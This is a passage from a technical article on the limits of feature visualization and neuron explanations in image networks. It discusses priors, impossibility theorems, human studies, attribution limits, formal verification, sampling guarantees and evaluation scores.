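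The researcher also chooses what to maximize. Maximizing a classifier's output for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, tends to produce an image that also strongly activates the output for "impala", sometimes more strongly than the one for "hartebeest". To see what distinguishes the two, the researcher can maximize the hartebeest output relative to all the others, but this replaces f with a different function.

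### Does a feature come from the prior or the network?

The most realistic pictures come from learned priors. Nguyen and co-authors trained a generator to draw realistic images, then searched over its 4,096 input numbers instead of pixels. The search can return only images the generator can draw.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful prior makes misleading visualizations more likely, because it is unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior, the network or both. Fel and colleagues say it is impossible to separate the two contributions when the prior is a generative model.

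Maximizing the "bell pepper" output of the image classifier CaffeNet with simpler priors may produce several pieces of pepper scattered across the image. This could mean that the network has learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or that changing pixels one by one rarely assembles a whole object. If a generator trained on photographs draws a whole pepper, that doesn't settle what the network has learned, because such a generator tends to draw coherent objects and may have supplied the shape.

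A test by Nguyen and colleagues answers part of this objection. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, then visualized its units with their general-purpose image generator. The visualizations had the swapped colours, so the network influenced colour more than the prior did. The generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images. This is good evidence that the prior doesn't make every image realistic, but it doesn't show where an object's shape comes from.

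In another example, they searched for images that would make a captioning network report a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported a bird. The visualizations suggested that a branch alone could produce the caption, and the edited photograph, which didn't depend on the generator, confirmed it.

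Differences between the pictures from two networks can come from the search even when both searches use the same prior. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the prior may suit one network better than the other, and that networks of different depths often need different search settings. A picture's realism also doesn't show how much of it comes from the unit. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their benchmark because such priors inevitably score well on resemblance to natural images.

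### When a prior makes the search more relevant

Defenders of priors can reply that most images a pixel search could return are unlike any photograph, so they are a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs. A prior directly addresses this gap between synthesized and natural inputs by keeping the search among realistic images.

The toy unit 3a − b shows when this reply works. Suppose that the two pixels differ by at most 0.1 in every natural image. If the search covers only such images, it returns (1, 0.9) with an activation of 2.1, the same picture that the penalty produced at λ = 5. The conclusion that the unit responds to overall brightness is now correct for natural images, because 3a − b is always within 0.1 of 2a for them. It is still wrong about what each pixel does, since brightening the second pixel alone lowers the activation.

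The reply therefore succeeds if the search covers the same images the viewer wants to make predictions about and the viewer doesn't extend the conclusion to other images. A generator meets the first condition only as far as it can produce everything that matters in real photographs and nothing very different from them. If it can't produce a pattern the unit responds to, the visualization will omit that pattern, however strongly photographs of it activate the unit.

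The two-function lemma still applies even if the search is perfectly restricted to photographs, but the restriction can narrow the range between the highest and lowest activations. If the search for the weighted-sum unit of the previous section covered only a million typical inputs, the halfway guess would be off by at most about 5 on those inputs instead of 388, but it would still be the same guess for every input.

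## Do the worst-case theorems apply to trained networks?

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues prove that for every decoder there is some unit whose visualization misleads it, but not that training ever produces such a unit. Someone who relies on visualizations can therefore accept the theorems and still object that the counterexamples may never occur in trained networks.

### The objection from training

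Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them step by step to fit real photographs, which share edges, textures and objects. The resulting units may all come from a small, well-behaved part of the set of functions a network can compute. Similarly, any rule for guessing a missing letter will fail on some string of letters, but readers of English fill in missing letters easily because people don't write random strings.

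Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions made of a few straight pieces, not convoluted ones that training would never learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They add that an observer currently cannot know in advance whether their own reading of the picture will be right for a given unit. They concede that counterexamples may be more or less likely depending on the training data, and that a theorem that took the learning algorithm into account would require detailed knowledge of which functions training produces. Because that knowledge would settle some very large questions in learning theory, they leave the theorem as an open problem.

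The reply about simplicity shows that a network could learn such a function if fitting the data required it, but not whether fitting photographs does. The small networks u and v from earlier differ in only two weights, but the labels determine which one training will approach.

The reply about knowing in advance is convincing for a single unit but weaker for a whole network. Someone who tests a decoder on a random sample of units can learn how often it works without knowing which of the other units it fails on. But the test requires measuring activations on other images, which the visualization doesn't provide.

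The same paper's experiments provide a better argument against the objection. In a trained ResNet-50, the researchers added a term to each of the 512 units in one layer. The term is exactly zero until a unit's activation exceeds any value that photographs produce, and then it dominates the activation. All 512 visualizations became nearly identical, while accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs didn't change. The altered network also gave the same answer as the original for all 10,000 photographs in a newer test set and for all 5,878 photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes.

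Since the two networks do equally well on photographs, fitting photographs does not rule out the misleading one. If training avoids such networks, the reason must be the initial weights and how training updates them. There is some reason to expect that it does, because a ReLU that returns zero for every training image receives no gradient. Training would therefore not build an elaborate hidden term of this kind, though it would not remove an existing one either.

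Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a milder version of the problem in an unaltered network, Inception-V1. They took units in the last layer, each of which stands for a class such as "airplane", and compared the activations that different images caused in every earlier layer. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, photographs of a class resembled that class's visualization no more than they resembled photographs of other classes, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Photographs from two other collections, one chosen to be unlike ImageNet, did not show a comparable drop in similarity, so an ordinary change of image source doesn't explain the result.

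This makes it harder to assume that the network processes a unit's visualization and a photograph in the same way. It doesn't show that the visualization is wrong, because two images can activate the same final unit through different paths in the network and still show the same object.

### How well people predict trained units

Experiments with people test the objection more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1. They covered part of each copy with a square filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it affected the activation least. Participants chose which copy activated the unit more, so guessing would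 be correct 50 percent of the time. Each group of 50 crowdworkers saw a different kind of reference image, and two of the authors did the task as experts.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% | 69% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

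(The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for synthesized images.) Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. The earlier study by Borowski and her co-authors found photographs more helpful than synthesized images, but this one did not, although Geirhos and colleagues write that both did.

The figure that best supports the objection is the 60 percent accuracy of people who saw no visualization. Nobody could expect to beat chance this way with arbitrary functions, so trained units are far from arbitrary. Two simple rules did even better. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch. Much of what people can predict about trained units comes from what such units have in common, and the synthesized images removed only about a fifth of the errors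 people made without them.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because the experiment reports an average over units from one trained network, and an average of 67 percent is compatible with many failures. Accuracy varied widely between units. Most were close to chance or just above it, and one, in an early pooling branch, was clearly below. The visualization may not be the cause of that unit's low score, because accuracy usually depended much more on the unit than on the kind of reference image. The task also uses only photographs near the top of a unit's activation range, with one patch missing, so it doesn't measure how well people predict typical activations.

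Newer studies are slightly more favorable to visualizations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same occlusion task with 174 participants, three networks and newer methods, including the one that fixes the magnitudes of an image's waves. Both the visualization method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. But all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class, so a recognizable picture reveals most of the answer. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people how well visualizations matched a given word or a set of strongly activating photographs, and their method did best. That measures whether people recognize what the picture shows, which is a weaker test than predicting an activation.

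In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the task used by Borowski and her co-authors, in which people pick the more activating of two photographs. Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's ranking, which should give people almost no information. Accuracy was still 60.0 percent for units of ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. People can often answer correctly by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating examples. Scores on this task therefore overstate what people learned from the strongly activating examples, by amounts that differ between networks.

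In the replacement task, people study a feature and then click on the part of a new photograph where they think it is active, so they can't answer by ruling out a second photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the median scores for six vision transformers ran from 71 to 86. Networks whose features were active in small, compact regions scored higher, while accuracy on standard tasks made no difference. Participants saw a synthesized image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so the scores don't measure how much the maximizing input alone helped.

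The same study supports the reply that observers can't tell in advance which units they understand. When people described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, even though it ranked last both for locating features and for agreement between descriptions.

### Are straighter units easier to predict?

If the theorems matter in practice, people should do better on units whose functions are simpler. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which human scores already existed. For each unit, they ran 512 steps of gradient ascent from each of 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Small angles mean the search keeps going in nearly the same direction.

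Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to have better human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). The scores were almost uncorrelated with how far the whole path strayed from a straight line between its first and last images (0.02, p = 0.86).

Path linearity fits the theory better than its name suggests, because a function need not be linear to produce a straight path. Without added constraints, gradient ascent also follows a straight path for a unit whose activation depends on one direction and rises along it, and for a unit whose activation falls evenly with distance from a preferred image. For these classes of unit, the maximizing input reveals the most about other inputs.

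But the correlation is weak evidence. With 84 units, a value of −0.36 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.16 and −0.53, and it accounts for only 13 percent of the variation in the ranks. The researchers examined paths of every length, from the first steps to the full search, and the result holds only for the first few steps. If they had made 50 independent comparisons, there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance alone. Their comparisons overlapped, so the true figure is hard to state. Some third property, such as a unit's depth in the network, could also affect both the angles and the human scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary. Researchers could test the relationship fairly by fixing the number of steps beforehand and using new units, or by training networks to have straighter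 paths and seeing whether people's scores improve.

### What an average-case theory would need

An average over units requires a probability for each function. Nobody knows these probabilities for trained networks, but mathematicians know them for very wide networks with random weights. A unit in such a network adds up many small, independent contributions, so its activation on any image follows a bell curve across random draws of the weights. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that the activations on several images follow a joint bell curve. This makes the unit a *Gaussian process*, a random function completely described by its average and the correlation between its values at each pair of inputs.

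Suppose activations average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a unit returns M at image b. If activations at b and at a new image x have correlation ρ, the best guess for f(x) is ρM, and the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). For M = 3 this gives:

| Correlation with b | Best guess for f(x) | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.14 |
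| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A high activation thus gives a lot of information about images that correlate strongly with b and almost none about other images. No function class with hard limits gave this result, because the viewer had to allow equally for every function in the class, including the strangest.

How fast the correlation falls depends on the network. For a unit that reads one very wide layer of random ReLU neurons without added constants, and for two images of equal length at an angle θ, the correlation is

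ρ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

It is 0.99 at 10 degrees, 0.76 at 45 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. The 0.32 at 90 degrees comes from an offset that raises or lowers a unit's activation on all images together, so it doesn't help to tell one image from another.

The table treats b as a single measured image, but a maximizing input also has the highest activation of any image. Knowing this lowers the guesses somewhat, because no other activation can exceed M. The maximum can also provide some information about distant images. Half the variance in the formula above comes from the term (cos θ)/2, which a randomly drawn weighted sum would produce. If a unit were only a weighted sum, its maximizing input on a ball would give the direction of its weight vector. In a wide random network, the maximizing input therefore keeps part of that information, even about distant images, mixed with the effects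 of the unit's nonlinear behaviour.

In some extremely wide networks, training hardly moves the weights, leaves the correlations unchanged, and only constrains the network's output near the training images. The theory remains exact there, but the hidden units stay nearly random, so there is little point in asking what they detect. In the networks that people visualize, hidden units learn features and the correlations change with the data, and no comparable formula exists for these networks.

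Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, share the objection's premise that a trained network represents only a restricted set of functions, limited by its data, design and training method. They also hold that the network resolves structure in the data only down to a certain level of detail, and conjecture that this structure reflects a hierarchy of features. Even if they are right, this describes the network's behaviour on data. A search for a maximizing input that ends far from any photograph may have left the region where the data restricted the function.

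### Impossibility results for other explanations

Researchers have proved similar limits for *feature attribution*, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the prediction with the network's output on a set of baseline inputs, such as the training data or a black image. Both are *complete*, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline output. Both are also *linear*, meaning if a network adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

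Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether such scores can distinguish between two ways the network might behave when one feature changes slightly, for instance whether its output rises or falls. They make two assumptions:

- some baseline inputs lie outside the small interval in question;
- the function class is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

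ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption when the behaviour inside the interval is piecewise linear. Under these assumptions, no test based on a complete and linear method can guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof changes the function outside the interval to give the score any desired value, while keeping the behaviour inside the same. Two networks that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have the same score.

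In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a different kind of "no free lunch" theorem. They treat an explanation as a simple model, usually a linear one, that approximates the network f in some neighbourhood. Let d be the largest error, over all inputs, of the simple model that minimizes this error. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. For example, the straight line that best fits x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/8, and its largest error is 1/8. Every other line is off by at least that much somewhere in the interval. The proof assumes very little about the simple models or the measure of error, but if f is itself one of the simple models, d is 0 and the bound is trivial.

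| Result | What the explanation reports | Main assumption | What has no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | A unit's highest and lowest points | Very different functions can share these points | Predicting other inputs better than halfway |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | A score for each feature at one input | Behaviour near the input and far from it can vary separately | Telling apart two behaviours near that input |
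| Han and colleagues | A simple model fitted in one neighbourhood | The network is not itself a simple model | A good fit in every other neighbourhood |

The objection from training applies to the first two results, in which the observer doesn't know which function they have. It doesn't apply to the third, because Han and colleagues fix a single function, which could be a trained network. The limit in their result comes from the simplicity of the explanation, so training could weaken it only by making the network itself nearly simple. But their theorem doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood contains any input that matters.

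For attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained networks behave as the theorem allows. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attribution scores revealed the direction and strength of a feature's local effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better, which suggests that the weakness the theorem identifies affected SHAP and Integrated Gradients there. On images, every method was close to guessing, including the gradient, so something other than the theorem must have made that task hard. The experiment gives reason not to assume that the counterexamples are only theoretical, but it didn't test maximizing inputs.

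The paper also contains an average-case theorem, but its conclusion depends on the baseline. For example, let f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Then f is rising at x = 1 if a is above 0.5. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) minus the average baseline output. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.78, so its sign is wrong for 31 percent of functions. If the baseline is always 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 0.2, and its sign is wrong for only 2 percent. This contradicts the theorem as printed, which gives an error rate of at least 25 percent for both baselines, so the theorem needs a further condition on the baseline's average.

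*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) takes a step towards including training. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof's core assumption, the "Rashomon property", is roughly that several models fit the data equally well but rely on different features. This concerns models that training could plausibly return, a much smaller set than all the functions a network can represent. A similar theorem for visualizations would need two equally good trained networks with matching pictures but different activations on photographs.

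### Guarantees for one network at a time

Another way to work without a theory of what training usually produces is to examine the specific network at hand. Its weights determine its function, so the worst case is only over inputs, and software called a neural-network verifier can sometimes bound it.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for *circuits*, small parts of a network that supposedly account for some behaviour. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The check covers every input within a chosen distance of some example images, not just a sample. On standard vision networks, their method found circuits with such guarantees, while circuits chosen by testing samples stopped matching the network after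 tiny changes to the input.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verification to language models. Researchers often explain such a model through a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that imitates part of it with more readable features. The paper bounds how far the imitation can deviate when synonyms replace words in the text. In the small model GPT-2, the certified error grew in later layers. The errors found by deliberate attacks also grew, so the verifier's loose bounds are not the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its certified error by about 90 percent, but still only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20. The model itself may be partly responsible, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases.

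These verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore built the set for each layer from the variants they had observed there, so the guarantee doesn't extend from the original text to that layer. Greenspan and colleagues hope for guarantees that scale better. They want to use renormalization, which physicists use to discard fine detail while keeping large-scale behaviour, and to bound how much the discarded detail can matter. So far this is a research agenda, with no theorem about trained networks.

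A verifier could in principle check a prediction made from a visualization, such as that every image within a certain distance of a photograph activates the unit above half its range. The distance would have to be small enough for the verifier to handle. A claim like "this unit responds to fur" is harder to check, because the set of images has to be defined mathematically and nobody has defined fur that way.

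## Do more images remove the limit?

One maximizing image doesn't show how a unit responds to other images, so an obvious remedy is to show more images, either from repeated searches or from a dataset. This practice is still common. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), for example, uses a vision-language model to classify whether a unit responds to one feature or to several unrelated ones, based on the unit's top 20 images.

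Geirhos and colleagues point out that their impossibility results extend to this remedy, because two simple functions can share five or ten maxima and still behave very differently quite close to them. They don't write out such a pair, but it is easy to build. Pick any ten images. For an image x, let r be the distance from x to the nearest of the ten, divided by the largest value that this distance takes anywhere in the cube. Then compare the units

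(1 − r)¹⁰ and 1 − r¹⁰.

Both units return 1 at the ten chosen images and nowhere else, and both fall as r grows until they reach 0 at the same farthest point. But at r = 0.5 the first returns 0.001 and the second 0.999, and at r = 0.1 the first returns 0.35 and the second almost exactly 1. By the two-function lemma, a decoder given all ten maxima, the minimum and the activation at each of these points is still off by at least 0.499 for one of the units. The same construction works for a hundred images or a million.

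The ten strongest photographs in a dataset add one bound, since no other photograph in that dataset can activate the unit more strongly than the tenth. This bound is usually weak. For the weighted-sum unit from earlier and a million random inputs, it lowers the largest error of the halfway guess by about 6 percent.

The main advantage of photographs is that they are real inputs, so there is little doubt that the network could encounter them. Several photographs may also reveal a second peak that a single picture misses, if that peak is nearly as high as the first. But tampering can make photographs misleading too. Geirhos and colleagues note that their hidden term for misleading visualizations could be set to switch on for the top 5 percent of photographs.

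Top images also leave out whatever suppresses a unit. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) use the term "encoded absence" for cases where the presence of a concept lowers a unit's activation. They built a small network in which one output equals rightward motion minus leftward motion, like certain motion-detecting neurons in fruit flies. The output's top examples showed rightward motion but didn't reveal that leftward motion lowered the output. The minimizing input did reveal this, provided that the search used the activation before ReLU. A minimizing input is therefore useful, but even with it we can't predict the unit's responses to other inputs, because the two units above share their minimum as well.

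### A random sample instead

Top images all come from one end of a unit's activation range, so adding more of them leaves the rest of the range unobserved. Images drawn at random, without regard to activation, provide a guarantee that holds for every unit, including one designed to mislead.

Suppose a researcher fixes an explanation, and a rule for turning it into predictions, before seeing any test images. Let e(x) be the prediction error on image x, scaled between 0 and 1, for example the gap between predicted and actual activation as a share of the unit's range. Let μ be the true average error over some source of images, and ē the average error on n images drawn independently from that source.

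A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so ē has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a precise guarantee. For one image and any positive λ, the average of exp(λ(e − μ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). Because the images are independent, the factors for n images multiply to at most exp(nλ²/8). The probability that ē exceeds μ by t or more is then at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for falling short by t, so

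P(|ē − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

If the researcher accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the margin is

t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 10,000 and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.69/20,000) = 0.014.

This calculation uses neither the unit's function nor the number of pixels. It guarantees that the researcher will know roughly how large the error is, even if the error is large. For the units x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰, the straight-line decoder has an average error of 0.41, and a test on 10,000 random brightness values would give an error between about 0.39 and 0.43. The test wouldn't improve the explanation, but the researcher would know it was poor.

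If the researcher tries 1,000 explanations on the same images and keeps the best, its score may partly reflect luck. The researcher can allow for this by giving each candidate a failure probability of 0.05/1,000, so that the probability of any failure among them is at most 0.05. The margin then becomes √(ln(40,000)/20,000) = 0.023.

| Random test images | Margin for one explanation, fixed in advance | Margin for the best of 1,000 |
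|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.230 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 50,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so even an enormous search widens it only slightly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes units by logical formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white". About 1,200 concepts, taken three at a time with three connectives, give some 15 billion formulas, yet with 10,000 images the margin would rise only to 0.037. The paper's algorithm provably finds the formula that best matches a unit on a given dataset, but that formula may still do worse on new images. The usual shortcut search missed the best formula for the dataset in 10 to 40 percent of cases with overlapping concepts.

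### What the sample does not cover

The guarantee concerns an average, so it allows large errors on rare inputs. An explanation that is right about all 10,000 test images may still be wrong about 0.03 percent of images from the same source, because a sample of that size would miss such failures about 5 percent of the time. If a system handles a million images a day, the explanation would then be wrong about 300 of them, and all 300 could show the same unusual animal.

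A low average error can also be trivial to achieve. If a unit is active on one photograph in 1,000, the explanation "never active" is wrong on only 0.1 percent of photographs. The researcher therefore has to compare an explanation's error with that of a constant guess, or use a score that doesn't reward ignoring rare events.

The guarantee also does not carry over to another source of images without further assumptions. If every kind of image is at most three times as common in the new source as in the old one, the average error can at most triple. If the new source contains images that the old one never produces, there is no bound on the average error. An explanation of a unit in the ResNet-50 with 512 nearly identical visualizations could pass any test on photographs and still be completely wrong about synthesized images.

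### A guarantee for automatic labels

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this reasoning to methods that label units with words. They observe that finding a concept that matches a given unit is roughly the inverse of training, which means finding a network that matches a given concept. This lets them use the standard tools of learning theory.

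In their framework, a concept is a function that gives the probability that an image shows something, such as a cat. A labelling method measures the similarity between the unit and each concept on a set of probing images, then returns the most similar concept. Their theorem assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the probing images are drawn independently from one source. With high probability, every measured similarity is within a margin r of its true value, so the chosen concept is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. If similarity is the share of images on which the unit and concept agree, r is the Hoeffding margin above, and for 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images the chosen concept is within 0.046 of the best.

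The best concept on the list may still describe the unit badly. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that write free text, since they have no fixed list. For those methods, the simplest way to check the finished description is to test it on fresh images.

For other measures of similarity, rare concepts make the margin much larger. One popular measure, AUROC, is the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. For a concept present in a fraction ρ of images, the margin is the Hoeffding margin divided by √(ρ(1 − ρ)). If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, 10,000 images give a margin of 0.43, nearly the full difference between a random score (0.5) and a perfect one (1). The margin is this large because only about ten of the images contain the concept, and the precision of the score depends almost entirely on them.

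Yan and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. With 1,000 candidate concepts, the gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as predicted. Simple agreement converged fastest of all the measures, for both common and rare concepts. That is no reason to prefer it, because agreement is high whenever the unit is rarely active and the concept rarely appears. In their rare-concept simulation, the unit counted as active on 5 percent of images and the concept appeared in 0.1 percent. The concept was present in under 2 percent of the images that activated the unit, yet the two agreed on 95.1 percent of all images, and a concept that never appears would have scored 95 percent.

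They also asked whether a label would survive a change of probing images. Their procedure draws 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and runs the labelling method on each. It then collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The table shows how often the most frequent label came up, averaged over units:

| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
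|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |

In several of these cases, reshuffling the same photographs changes the unit's label about half the time, so publishing a single label hides a lot of uncertainty.

A second theorem gives a probability that the collected labels include the right one. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a fixed margin. For a 5 percent error rate in a single run with 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, that margin has to be 0.046, and the right concept will rarely beat its near-synonyms by that much. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all resample the same photographs, so a concept missing from the original set is missing from every run. Stable labels can also be wrong, since a method that labelled every unit "object" would be perfectly stable. The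 procedure is therefore more convincing as a measure of instability than as a guarantee of correctness.

### Which scores can detect a bad explanation?

A random sample is of little use with a score that can't tell good explanations from bad ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores from the literature and from standard statistics. In their example, a unit that responds to pets is shown six photographs, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A score based only on the three images that activate the unit rates "animal" as highly as "pet". A score based only on the images that fit the explanation rates "dog" as perfect, because both dog images activate the unit. A score can single out "pet" only if it measures both how many of the activating images fit the explanation and how many of the images that fit the explanation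 activate the unit.

They turned this into two tests. Starting from the correct labels for a unit, the missing-labels test deletes half of them at random, as if the explanation were too specific. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, as if the explanation were too general. A sound score should fall both times. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of units, both in trained vision and language models and in idealized units that match a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for trained models:

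| Score | Units for which it fell after deleting labels | Units for which it fell after adding labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top-activating images that show the concept | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Share of concept images that activate the unit | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Agreement over all images | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| AUROC, as defined above | 53% | 100% | Fails |
| Correlation, half top images and half random | 88% | 60% | Fails |
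| Correlation over all images | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Overlap (images with both, divided by images with either) | 94% | 100% | Passes |

(The first score is called "recall" in this paper, but Yan and colleagues use that name for the second.)

The zero in the first row is unavoidable because adding labels never removes the concept from a top image, so the score can't fall. Explanations are usually judged this way, by whether they fit the top images, and a viewer does the same when checking an interpretation of a visualization against the top photographs. This check can't reveal that the explanation also fits thousands of images that leave the unit inactive.

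Mixing in random images helps less than one might expect. The mixed test used 25 images from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. If a concept appears in one image per 1,000, doubling the number of images labeled with it changes the label of one more image per 1,000, so the chance that any of the 25 random images changes is only 2.5 percent. Chiaburu and colleagues still use a mixed design, scoring each feature on five top images and five random ones, although they compare individual patches within the images, which may reduce the problem.

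Oikarinen and colleagues also applied the scores to units whose correct label is known, mostly in output layers, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation over all images reached 0.88, the top-image score 0.67 and the mixed correlation 0.66. They say that a reliable score must pass their two tests, but that passing doesn't guarantee a score is reliable.

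### Predicting activations on unseen photographs

Oikarinen and Weng's simulation test combines these requirements. It measures how well an explanation in words predicts a unit's activations on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that were not used to produce the explanation. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each photograph shows each concept in the explanation, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. This model is different from the one used to help write the explanations, so the two are less likely to make the same errors.

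Two scores compare the predictions with the truth. One is their correlation over all 10,000 photographs. For the other, the researchers replace the unit's activation with the prediction and see how much the network's loss changes. Here 1 means that the replacement changes nothing, and 0 means that it is no better than using the unit's average activation every time. The averages for the last group of layers in ResNet-50 were:

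| Explanation method | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN (top 15 images) | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection (top 0.5% of activations at each location) | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect (top 100 images) | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from a vision-language model | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The explanations built from top images, with a correlation of 0.19, account for less than 4 percent of the variation in a unit's activations, as one would expect if those images account for only a small share of the unit's effect. The weighted sums, with a correlation of 0.38, account for about 14 percent. They do better partly because they use several concepts. When a later study limited every method to one concept, the best correlation fell to 0.24, still higher than CLIP-Dissect's.

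None of these methods starts from a synthesized image, and the test can score a picture only after someone describes it in words. Still, the test is the closest available measure of what a description based on the top of the range can predict.

A vision-language model may also judge images differently from people. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, therefore used human raters. Rare concepts then become a problem again, because a small random sample often contains no image of the concept. The raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, a concept that appears in one image per 1,000 would get about 150 false sightings for every true one.

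The researchers dealt with the rarity by importance sampling. They sampled an image more often if the unit's activation and a model's guess about the concept suggested that it would contribute a lot to the correlation, then gave it proportionally less weight. This cut the number of labels needed about thirtyfold, and combining the ratings with Bayes' rule cut it another fivefold. The study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

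The study tested five explanation methods on 100 random units in each of two networks. The average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 when only human ratings determined the labels, and from 0.09 to 0.24 when a model's guesses contributed too. Two methods that use language models to write detailed descriptions did no better overall than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these methods focus on the top images, so their descriptions are too specific for the rest of the range.

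### What to check before relying on a visualization

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it. The checks below therefore start with the picture and move to evidence that doesn't depend on it.

1. Repeat the search from different starting points, and compare the activations with the highest one in a large collection of photographs. Even if no photograph beats the synthesized image, its activation is only a lower bound on the unit's maximum.

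2. Check whether the image activates the earlier layers in the way that photographs do. For an output unit, photographs of its class provide the comparison. If the image fails, treat it as evidence about synthesized inputs only. If it passes, it may tell you something about photographs, but this is not yet established.

3. Look at the strongest and weakest photographs and at the minimizing image. Together with the visualization, they justify a hypothesis about what raises and lowers the activation.

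4. Write the hypothesis down precisely enough for someone else to apply it, then test it on images made for the purpose, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does. Pairs that differ only in the supposed feature are best. If the activation changes as predicted, the feature affects the unit in images like these, though other features may affect it too.

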